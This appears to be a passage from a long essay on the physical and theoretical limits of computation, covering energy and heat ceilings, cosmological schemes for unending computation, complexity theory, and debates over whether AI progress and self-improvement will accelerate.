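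In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Anders Sandberg (1999) points out a second problem. A machine cannot undo what it learns from an unpredictable world, so it must eventually erase information to keep observing. Only a mind that ignored everything outside itself could avoid this.

### Power and waste heat on Earth

Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) reports on a working paper by Laughlin, Fred Adams and two colleagues about how growing computation would affect the Earth. They estimated that artificial computing used about two ten-millionths of the energy in the sunlight reaching the planet. They counted living things as computers too, since cells constantly copy the information in DNA. By this measure the biosphere did about a million times as much computing as all machines, and did it ten times as efficiently. If computing kept growing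 exponentially, it would need more power than the biosphere in about a century. Centauri Dreams gives roughly the same date for using up all 10^17 watts of sunlight at the surface, since exponential growth would soon make up the large difference between the two amounts.

Laughlin has since shortened the estimate. In *reversible* he writes that, on a straightforward extrapolation, computing would consume all the Earth's sunlight "within decades", because companies are installing chips faster than chips are becoming more efficient.

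These figures give a rough ceiling for ordinary, irreversible computing on Earth. Power use could double about 22 times before it equalled all of Earth's sunlight, and efficiency could double about 24 times before it reached the Landauer limit. Together that makes about 46 doublings, roughly the same as the gain from a person with pencil and paper to the machines of 2007. The world's total computing power would reach this ceiling in the early 22nd century if it doubled every two years, or in about 35 years if it grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for new AI chips.

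People will stop well short of using all the sunlight, since crops need it. Nuclear fusion could supply power without taking light from plants, but all of that power would end up as heat. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. For the Earth to shed twice as much heat as it does now, its absolute temperature would have to rise by about 19%, or some 50 degrees Celsius. Even 1% more heat would warm it by about 0.7 degrees.

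Laughlin and colleagues saw this as a problem for the singularity, since superhuman AI would have to arrive and change civilisation before the energy ran short. It affects only forecasts in which AI needs most of the remaining growth in hardware, not those that rely on better software. Centauri Dreams adds that economic growth is tied to growth in computing, so a halt would require a different economic model, and a permanent end to growth would be one form of stasis.

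Moving the computers into space would delay the problem. The Sun gives out 4 × 10^26 watts. Sandberg describes a swarm of solar collectors and computers around it, at the Earth's distance, that could erase about 8 × 10^45 bits per second. Laughlin puts the world's present computing at about 10^22 bit operations per second, so the swarm would allow 79 doublings. If it could somehow run at 3 kelvin, the temperature of empty space today, and use every watt, it would erase about 1.4 × 10^49 bits per second, allowing 90 doublings. A 10^30-fold increase takes almost 100 doublings, more than one star like the Sun could power unless most of the computing were reversible.

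Laughlin and colleagues also considered old stars that shed huge clouds of carbon-rich dust, which an advanced civilisation might organise into a computer. According to Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021), such a cloud would work best at a radius of 220 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and could process at most 3 × 10^50 bits per second. This is still only about 95 doublings. The Sun will not reach that stage for billions of years.

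The computing in Stross's *Accelerando* needs far less power than any of these. At the efficiency of a B200, reaching his threshold for a singularity across all the planets would take 10^23 watts, about one part in 4,000 of the Sun's output. The true figure would be higher, because an instruction does more than one of the chip's low-precision operations, but the margin is wide. Taking the planets apart would be harder than powering the computers.

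### Signal delay in very large machines

Signals also take time to cross a large machine, since nothing travels faster than light. Sandberg measures this delay by the number of basic steps a machine could take while a signal crosses it. For a human brain the number is about one, because a signal travelling at about 100 metres per second crosses a tenth of a metre in about a thousandth of a second, about as long as a nerve cell takes to respond. For the microprocessors of 1999 it was a hundredth or less.

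In a machine the size of a planet, which enthusiasts call a Jupiter brain, a signal takes tens of billions of times as long to cross the machine as a switch takes to operate. Sandberg sketched one named Zeus, a sphere of diamond-like material 9,000 kilometres in radius, with nearly twice the mass of the Earth. Its switches work in a trillionth of a second, and each processing node is 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in that time. The nodes form a surface layer only 1,350 metres thick, and connections between distant nodes fill nearly all the rest of the sphere.

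Sandberg's total of 5 × 10^37 nodes must be a mistake, because the whole sphere has room for only about 10^32 and the surface layer for about 5 × 10^28. If each node did one operation at a time, Zeus would perform 5 × 10^40 operations per second. Sandberg expected each node to contain many processors, so his figure of up to 10^49 may still be possible. Heat is the tighter limit. At a temperature of 4 kelvin, Zeus could radiate only 10^10 watts, the output of a few large power stations, which allows 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures per second. Even at the lower of these speeds, no more than one operation in 200 million could erase a bit.

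Signal delay limits the size of anything that has to act as a single mind, though a bigger machine can still do a great deal of work in parallel. Sandberg calculates that a mind running at human speed could spread over about 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it down. By the same reasoning, a mind a million times faster would have to fit within 30 metres. A Jupiter brain would therefore be more like a civilisation than a person, unless it thought slowly. Sandberg suggests a compromise like the one in the human brain, where fast local systems do most of the processing and a slower central one supervises.

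### Dyson's slow thinkers

None of these limits would stop a machine of fixed size from running for a very long time, but whether it could run for ever depends on the future of the universe. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) addressed this question in *Time without end*, partly in reply to his colleague Steven Weinberg, who had written that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more it also seems pointless. Dyson argued that nobody can calculate the far future in detail without considering how intelligent life might change it.

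Dyson assumed that the universe would go on expanding and cooling, and proposed that living things could cool with it and think more and more slowly. He supposed that a creature's rate of thought is proportional to its temperature T and its rate of energy use to T², so as it cools, each computation takes longer but uses less energy. Freese and Kinney explain in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* that if temperature falls with time as t^-α, with α above 1/2 and no higher than 1, the total amount of thought grows without limit while the total energy used stays finite.

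If α is 3/4 and time starts at 1, the creature has used 99% of all the energy it will ever need by time 10,000. By time 100 million it has done eleven times as much thinking as it had by time 10,000, and it still has a ten-thousandth of its energy left, which never runs out completely. The creature must also get rid of its waste heat, which becomes harder in the cold, so Dyson had it hibernate for longer and longer periods. He concluded that an open universe need not end in permanent stillness. He later told the interview archive Web of Stories that neighbours could stay in touch by radio, since they would have plenty of time to wait for messages that arrived ever more slowly.

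Sandberg notes that a system confined to a finite region has a finite number of possible states, so if it runs for ever it must eventually repeat itself. To avoid this, its memory has to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of time, which is all a simple counter needs. Dyson proposed analogue memory, but any finite region can hold only a limited amount of information. Without room to grow, an immortal civilisation would end up in the endless loop that Vinge feared for a single mind.

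### Tipler's collapsing universe

The physicist Frank Tipler proposed the opposite scheme, in which life lasts for ever because the universe collapses. He called the final moment the Omega Point. As Sandberg explains it, the universe shrinks at different rates in different directions, and life can draw energy from the difference. The temperature rises, so each bit takes more energy to process, but the available energy rises faster. If t is the time left before the end, temperature grows as t^(-1/3) and usable energy as 1/t. The number of bits that life can process grows as t^(-2/3), which goes to infinity as t approaches zero. Minds in this universe would have only a finite time left by the clock, but they would think faster and faster and never experience a last moment.

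The scheme would require engineers to steer the collapse of the entire universe so that no region lost contact with the rest. It also assumes that the collapse can continue to infinite density, though unknown effects of quantum gravity might stop or reverse it. Above all, the universe has to collapse, and Prospect's *The science of eternity* reports that this "big crunch" is out of favour with cosmologists, who expect the expansion to go on for ever.

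### How accelerating expansion undermines both schemes

In the late 1990s astronomers found evidence that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. As long as this acceleration lasts, Tipler's crunch cannot happen. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, showed that acceleration is also a problem for Dyson's scenario, even though that scenario needs a universe that expands and cools. They considered the simplest explanation of the acceleration, a cosmological constant, which is an energy of empty space whose density stays the same as the universe expands.

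Space expands so fast that signals sent from beyond a horizon about 18 billion light-years away will never reach us. Everything outside the local group of galaxy clusters gradually drifts towards this horizon and fades from view. In about 150 billion years, expansion will have stretched its light 5,000-fold, and in a little over two trillion years it will be undetectable. A civilisation can therefore collect only a finite amount of energy.

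The horizon also gives off faint radiation, with a temperature of about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. Nothing can stay colder than this without using energy to refrigerate itself, so Dyson's creatures can keep cooling with the universe only until they reach that temperature. After that, every erasure uses at least a fixed amount of energy, and a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of erasures. Hibernating doesn't avoid this limit, because the creatures need an alarm clock to wake them, and any clock uses power and will eventually fail.

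Krauss and Starkman also argued that life must end even without a cosmological constant. Matter would thin out faster than machines could gather it. Reversible computing would not help for ever, since a finite memory allows only a finite number of different computations, and a conscious being has to observe and forget. This wider argument is less secure than the one about horizons, because it depends on estimates of what the best possible mining machines could do and treats consciousness as computation. Krauss and Starkman also accept that exotic effects of strong gravity might offer a way out. The wider argument matters because nobody has shown that the energy of empty space is constant. If that energy faded away, the minimum temperature would fall towards zero, and only the wider argument would count against Dyson.

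Sandberg mentions that if new universes can form, a civilisation might escape into one through a wormhole or by making its own. Tipler objected that only a finite amount of information could get through each time. Nobody knows whether any of this is possible.

### The total and the 600-year ceiling

Five years later, Krauss and Starkman calculated the total in *Universal Limits on Computation*. They imagined a civilisation that sends out self-copying machines at nearly the speed of light to turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The machines can usefully travel only halfway to the horizon, because energy sent from further away would never get back. This leaves an eighth of the volume, and expansion weakens the returning beams to about an eighth of their energy on average, so the civilisation collects one part in 64 of what the horizon now encloses. That energy comes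 to about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, though a correction for the effect of matter on the present expansion would roughly double it. Dividing the uncorrected figure by the energy needed to process one bit at the minimum temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits, the most that anyone in one place could process in the whole future of the universe.

From this total they concluded that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. They don't show their working, but counting doublings from a single bit gives almost the same answer. The total, 1.35 × 10^120, is about 2^399, so reaching it takes 399 doublings, or 598 years at 18 months each.

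If this is the method used, the starting point is too low, because the world already does about 10^22 bit operations per second. Growth from there would use up the total after about 300 more doublings, which would take 450 years at 18 months per doubling or 600 years at two years.

The true ceiling must be much lower, because the matter is too far away. After 600 years, a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would hold a sphere 600 light-years in radius, while the energy in the calculation comes from billions of light-years away. Doubling the sphere's volume would take another 156 years, and the next doubling would take 197. Once a civilisation has made the best possible use of the matter within its reach, its computing power can grow only about as fast as the cube of time, so it cannot keep doubling at a steady rate.

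### Waiting for a colder universe

The total of 10^120 bits also depends on the civilisation computing at the minimum temperature, which the universe will not reach for more than a trillion years. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, asked whether it would make sense to wait. The background temperature of space is now about 3 kelvin and will fall by a factor of about 10^30. If the energy needed to erase a bit falls in proportion, a joule saved until then would power 10^30 times as much computing. In that case, the mass of the Earth, used as energy in the far future, would power more computing than the entire observable universe would today.

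They offered this as a possible reason why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Advanced civilisations may have claimed their territory long ago and then aestivated, the term for sleeping through a hot season, until the universe is cold enough. They would not need to wait until the very end. Space will cool to about 10^-8 kelvin in about 270 billion years, and below that temperature quantum effects begin to cause more errors than heat does. Computing at the final temperature would also be extraordinarily slow, because a civilisation the size of a galaxy supercluster would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from one erased bit.

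Charles Bennett, the physicist who showed that computing can be reversible, replied with Hanson and Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that Sandberg and colleagues had misidentified the scarce resource. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that a civilisation must dump its entropy into the background radiation, where the energy needed to erase a bit depends on temperature. But the universe is full of things that are not yet in equilibrium, such as hot stars near cold planets, and these can absorb entropy too. In such a system, erasing one random bit uses up one bit of existing order, at any temperature.

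They give the example of two bodies, one hotter than the other. An ideal engine running between them can power the erasure of bits until their temperatures are equal. The entropy from the erased bits goes into the colder body. The number of bits erased depends only on how far from equilibrium the bodies were at the start, not on the background radiation, so waiting does not increase it.

Bennett and colleagues accept that waiting would eventually help, but only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and run it down to a uniform temperature. Even then, it could wall off some of the background radiation and use it as a new cold body. They conclude that, instead of sleeping, a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should take control of matter as early as it can, because every star left to itself wastes order that nobody will get back.

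The reply is convincing on the thermodynamics, and Sandberg confirmed that it summarised the original argument fairly. Bennett and colleagues admit that both models are crude and omit parts of real cosmology, such as the falling density of the radiation. The dispute also does not affect the larger question of whether computing can last for ever. Sandberg and colleagues themselves say that a final temperature above zero makes the number of irreversible computations finite, however long a civilisation waits.

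### What remains possible

Physics therefore excludes computing power that grows without limit and, if the energy of empty space stays constant, life that never ends. It is a much weaker objection to immortality in the sense of a life with no fixed limit. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that the chemistry of one human body makes or breaks up to 10^22 molecular bonds per second, which they count as operations. If running a person took that many bit erasures each second, Krauss and Starkman's total would support ten billion people for about 4 × 10^80 years each. Matter might not last that long, because protons may decay. If they do, it takes at least 10^34 years, according to Sandberg and colleagues, which is about a trillion trillion times the present age of the universe.

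Computing also has room to grow in the nearer future. Even without reversible computing, the limits on Earth are tens of trillions of times above the present level, and a civilisation that used the whole Sun could go more than a billion times further. Another 20 or 30 doublings would break no known law of physics, but 100 would require either reversible computing on a huge scale or computers around many stars.

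## Theory and measurement: what more computing buys

Physics leaves room for at least another 20 or 30 doublings of computing power. How much those doublings would help depends on the problem. With a trillion times more computing, some methods can handle an input a trillion times larger, while others can handle one only slightly larger.

### What a 10^30-fold increase buys

Computer scientists judge a method by how fast its number of steps grows with n, the size of the problem. An exhaustive search through n yes-or-no choices has to try 2^n combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. A 10^30-fold increase in computing power is about 100 doublings, so it lets the search cover about 100 more choices, whether the old machine could handle 50 or 5,000. If a method's number of steps grows as n^3, the same increase lets it handle a problem ten billion times larger in the same time, because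 10^30 is the cube of 10^10.

| How the cost grows | What 10^30 times more computing allows |
|---|---|
| n | A problem 10^30 times larger |
| n^2 | A problem 10^15 times larger |
| n^3 | A problem 10^10 times larger |
| n^100 | A problem twice as large |
| 2^n | A problem about 100 bits larger |
| (n − 1)!/2, the number of round trips through n cities | 41 cities instead of 21 |

Codebreaking shows how little an exhaustive search gains from faster computing. A chip that made 10^15 guesses per second could try every 74-bit key in under a year. A chip 10^30 times faster could do the same for 174-bit keys. Many encryption systems use 256-bit keys, and trying all of those would take the faster chip almost 4 × 10^24 years.

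Weather forecasting is closer to the n^3 case. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) note that each doubling of a weather model's resolution takes about eight times as much computing. The American model they describe divides the atmosphere into blocks 13 kilometres wide. With 10^30 times as much computing, the blocks could shrink to about a thousandth of a millimetre. Forecasts would not improve in proportion, and might improve only slightly, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow into large errors later.

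### Finding an answer and checking it

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can always solve in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains those for which a yes answer has a short proof that a machine can check quickly. For example, finding a round trip through a thousand cities that is shorter than a given distance may be hard, but checking the length of a proposed trip is easy. This problem is NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

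Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest route through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be more than 69 units shorter. It took them until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, to show that no route was shorter at all. Helsgaun's route was already the best, so the last 14 months of computing didn't help anyone who only wanted a route to drive.

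In early December 2026, it was still unknown whether P and NP are the same. Most researchers suspect that they differ, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). If they are the same, the fast algorithms for NP problems might still be useless in practice. An algorithm with a running time of n^100, where n is the size of the problem, counts as fast by the definition of P, but a 10^30-fold increase in computing power would only about double the size of problem it could handle.

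Even if P and NP differ, hard problems can have methods much faster than exhaustive search. Solving 3-SAT means deciding whether some setting of yes-or-no variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the work must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute the hypothesis. When the work grows more slowly than exponentially, extra computing power can solve much larger problems. For example, if the number of steps grew as 2^√n, 10^30 times more computing would take a machine from 10,000 variables to about 40,000, compared with only 10,100 if the steps grew as 2^n.

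A month later, the two companies separately proved the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P versus NP for calculations built from additions and multiplications. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a grid of numbers. They differ only in the signs of their terms, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Mathematicians have long had a fast method for the determinant, and the new proofs rule one out for the permanent. The proofs do not settle P versus NP, but the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson now feels that a proof that P and NP differ may not be far away, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

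### Matrix multiplication: a large gain and a floor

A better method can gain as much speed as many doublings of hardware, but it can't reduce the work below the minimum that the problem requires. Researchers now know roughly what that minimum is for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Modern AI depends on this operation.

The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n^3 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A larger matrix can be split into a 2-by-2 grid of blocks, and each block can be split again in the same way. Using Strassen's method at every level reduces the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the school method takes 1,073,741,824 multiplications and Strassen's takes 282,475,249, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado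 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

Other mathematicians had reduced the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent could be reduced to 9/4, or 2.25, and in November the company published another showing that it could go no lower. According to iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the second proof shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted.

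The proof of the floor uses a different problem, checking several separate lists for repeated items. If the exponent were below 9/4, the networks that do this checking could be compressed to a size smaller than the task allows. The obvious minimum for the exponent is 2, because the answer has n^2 entries and a machine must write them down. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove a floor above 2.

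Multiplying the 1,024-by-1,024 matrices takes at least about three million multiplications, so no method can beat the school method by more than a factor of 362 at that size, which is equivalent to about 8.5 doublings of hardware. Larger matrices leave more room for improvement. At a million rows and columns, reducing the exponent from 3 to 2.25 would save a factor of about 30,000 if nothing else changed. A 10^30-fold increase in computing would allow matrices 10^10 times larger with the school method and about 2 × 10^13 times larger with the best exponent. It could never allow matrices 10^15 times larger, because that would require an exponent of 2.

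Data centres cannot yet make these savings. The exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become extremely large. At practical sizes, fixed overheads, memory access and chip design matter too, as IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) points out. The floor applies only to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. A program can do less work if its matrices are mostly zeros or if a rough answer will do.

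Proofs that a problem needs a lot of computation are rare. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that after the November paper came out, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a second important result in it, a proof that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for duplicates grows slightly faster than the length of the list. For comparable problems and general circuits, nobody had previously proved more than growth in proportion to the length. So people who say a problem will always be too hard for computers are usually relying on a conjecture or on the lack of a better method so far.

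### What computing bought in five fields

To measure the returns to computing in practice, Thompson and colleagues collected historical records of how well computer systems in five fields performed and how much computing power they used. They then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times more computing | Variation that computing accounts for | Data points |
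|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Temperature error | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit less | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, out of 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration at BP | Exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

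In every field studied, each tenfold increase in computing power produced the same improvement, so steady progress required exponential growth in computing. The average error of a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. Halving the error is estimated to take about 28 doublings of computing power.

The percentages in the table probably overstate the effect of computing. Computers, programs and measuring instruments all improved over the same decades, so a line fitted to one of them will include some of the effect of the others. Thompson and colleagues say that their figures include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. They rely on tests within each field for evidence of cause and effect. For instance, meteorologists can run a one-hour calculation for two hours to see what they would gain from a computer twice as fast.

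Some of the data are also thin. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers on protein folding but could extract computing figures for only five systems. They had planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because the data were too few or looked unreliable. Their estimates for BP oddly imply that its success rate was falling even as its computing power grew by about 70% a year. They estimate that this growth added only ten percentage points a year, while the success rate would have fallen by 14 points a year with constant computing power because the easy wells were running out.

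Whether returns diminish can depend on the units. A chess player with a 242-point lead in Elo rating should score about 80% against the weaker player, or odds of four to one. Each tenfold increase in computing adds about that many points, so it multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about four. The same results look like slow progress in rating points and rapid progress in odds.

None of these trends can continue through 30 orders of magnitude. If each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error in a three-day forecast by a third of a degree, the error would reach zero after nine such increases. Chess performance must also have a ceiling, because nobody can improve on perfect play.

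The study's data end by 2021, before the boom in AI chatbots. Thompson and colleagues warned that progress in many fields would become too expensive if computing stopped getting cheaper. AI companies have since been willing to pay far more, as their rapidly growing spending on chips shows. Developers have also improved their models without always using more computing to train them. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used less computing to pretrain GPT-5 in 2025 than it had for GPT-4.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text.

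### Would software keep up?

Critics of the singularity had long argued that faster hardware would not by itself produce better software. In *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier observed that as processors became faster and memory cheaper, programs became slower and more bloated, which used up the gains from better hardware.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued more broadly in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that programmers would need either a detailed scientific understanding of the human brain or a completely new design for an intelligent machine. They expected both to come slowly because of a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make the next advance.

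Lanier's complaint fits word processors that are slow to open, but it doesn't apply to all software. In a test that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second, first beat Kasparov in 1996. Chess programmers had a clear goal and could measure every improvement, unlike most people who write office software.

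The complexity brake has not stopped AI either. Developers have trained very capable models without understanding the brain or knowing in much detail how the models themselves work. In November 2026 the research group METR reported on progress at Anthropic, using the company's internal data. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. A brake could appear later, and it may be stronger in sciences such as biology, where experiments are slow.

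In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh accepted that machines might become more intelligent than people but gave six reasons to doubt that they would then improve at a runaway pace. Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, answered all six in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), although he had made similar arguments himself a year before Walsh.

Walsh argues that speed alone doesn't make anything more intelligent, since a dog that thought much faster would still not play chess. Yampolskiy replied that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training, and that an old processor too slow to transcribe live speech could do it if it ran faster. But the processor needs a speech program that already works. Speed makes a good but slow method usable and gives a machine more time to search for a new one, but it doesn't guarantee the search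 will succeed.

Walsh also argued that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Yampolskiy thought this was probably the strongest of the six objections, but replied that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. That makes further improvement likely, but it doesn't determine how large each improvement will be.

If each improvement is smaller than the last, the total may never exceed some limit. Yampolskiy answered this objection with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose sum grows without limit even though its terms keep shrinking. But the sum grows very slowly, reaching only about 70 after 10^30 terms. A machine that improved itself in this way would have no ceiling, but it would improve too slowly to count as an intelligence explosion.

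Walsh argued from complexity theory that some problems are undecidable, so no amount of computing will solve them in general. For example, no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Yampolskiy accepted this but pointed out that a machine need not solve such problems to be superintelligent, since people can't solve them in general either.

### Gwern's reply to the argument from complexity

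The writer Ramez Naam used complexity theory to argue more directly against an intelligence explosion. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team. The new machine would have only about 70% of its designer's intelligence, so the process would not lead to runaway growth.

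The essayist Gwern Branwen replied to Naam and others in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which breaks the general argument into eight steps. The argument holds that most important tasks are in difficult complexity classes, so even the best machine can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals can, and that the rewards and long-term consequences of doing so are small. Gwern considered each of the first five steps either questionable or false.

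The first step fails because complexity theory mostly concerns methods that give the exact best answer even in the worst case, which people rarely need. Exhaustive search for the shortest round trip is impractical beyond a few dozen cities, yet researchers have found a route through 85,900 cities and proved it was the shortest. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. A machine can also exploit special features of the cases it meets, or change the task to make it easier, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision follows white lines on the floor.

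Naam gave protein folding as one example of a problem that stays hard. A medium-sized protein might have 10^300 possible shapes, so 10^30 times more computing would make almost no difference to an exhaustive search. But DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of many proteins accurately, because it learned from known structures instead of trying every possibility.

Naam's calculation also holds hardware fixed, whereas a capable machine could obtain more. And a small advantage can have large effects if it compounds. An extra gain of 1% in each round produces a twofold lead after about 70 rounds.

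Gwern's reply convincingly rebuts the claim that complexity theory rules out powerful AI. People can't solve every hard problem efficiently, so an AI system needs only better shortcuts than theirs to outdo them. The reply doesn't show that such shortcuts exist for any particular task, such as curing ageing, so anyone whose forecast depends on one still has to give a reason to expect it.

### Dettmers's forecast, one year on

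Dettmers' case against rapid progress in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) rested on chips. He defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do everything people can, including physical work.

A chip has to move data from memory to the circuits that calculate with it. Smaller transistors make calculation much more efficient but help less with moving data, so memory now fills nearly all of a chip. Dettmers wrote that the performance of AI chips for their cost stopped improving in any fundamental way around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have made one-time improvements, such as faster memory and arithmetic with shorter numbers. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers brought large gains, but he thought there was little left to cut.

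Dettmers combined this with the pattern that Thompson and colleagues had found. If linear progress takes exponentially more computing, developers can afford it only while chips keep getting exponentially better. Once chips stop improving, the cost of each step rises exponentially. He estimated that the industry had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" left.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. The best training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed, and models answering users often use less than 10%. Fu also argued that the models of 2025 had been trained on old hardware, so they didn't yet reflect what the newest chips could do.

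The two positions are closer than they sound. When they debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers stressed the burden of moving data and Fu stressed the performance that developers were failing to use, but waiting for data is one reason chips sit idle. The unused performance is also limited. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would make training five times as fast, which is 2.3 doublings. This could matter a great deal over the next few years, but not in a forecast that needs a hundred doublings.

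So far, the evidence is against Dettmers. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

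Chips have improved as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled. The average chip it shipped was therefore about 20% more powerful. AI progress has sped up in the year when Dettmers thought it might start to stall. He could answer that these chip gains still come from features that will run out, and the longer version of his forecast has another year to go.

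### Algorithmic progress beside hardware

Much of that progress did not come from larger training runs. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier growth pattern, GPT-5 alone would have taken 10^27 in 2025.

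Kaplan compared models' pretraining loss, which measures their error in predicting text, with their scores on a general index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 and scored only 137. Reinforcement learning can produce differences like these. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks such as programming and receives rewards for success.

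The reinforcement learning behind these gains also used computing. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress but called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates the rate of algorithmic progress. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old systems with new ones. The paper therefore uses a statistical model to put the ability of every AI system and the difficulty of every test on one scale, even for systems that never took the same tests. It then compares ability with the amount of computing used in training. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, reaching a given level of ability takes about a sixth as much training computing each year as it did the year before.

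A sixfold gain each year means doubling about every four and a half months, while the price-performance of AI chips doubles every 1.7 years. If both estimates are right, better methods now do much more than better chips to reduce the cost of training a model of a given ability. The sixfold figure is uncertain. An earlier study of the years 2012 to 2023 found a threefold gain per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a gain of between 16-fold and 60-fold per year, based on an analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. That analysis counts only models that reached a given level of ability with less computing than any before them, and it includes gains from training after pretraining.

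Hardware and algorithms are also hard to separate. In 2017 and 2018, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computing, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. It would have helped much less on the small computers of an earlier decade.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends on growth in computing, because developers need computers for their experiments. In their model, slower growth in computing slows algorithmic progress, and better software alone cannot set off an intelligence explosion. That conclusion follows from the assumption, so it isn't independent evidence against such an explosion. If AI systems learn to get more out of each experiment,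 algorithmic progress could depend less on growth in computing.

Algorithmic progress must also run out for any fixed task. If algorithms became six times more efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take a single operation after about 33 years, which is absurd. The trend must end before then, probably long before. Nobody has found the minimum number of operations needed to train a machine to think.

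## The historical record: computing's past growth and what followed

Computing power has already grown a trillionfold once, and that growth did not end history, wipe out humanity or make people immortal. This is the simplest argument against expecting another such increase to do any of these things. Its strength depends on what grew, what changed along with it, and whether the next increase will be of the same kind.

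### A clerk, an abacus and a microprocessor on one scale

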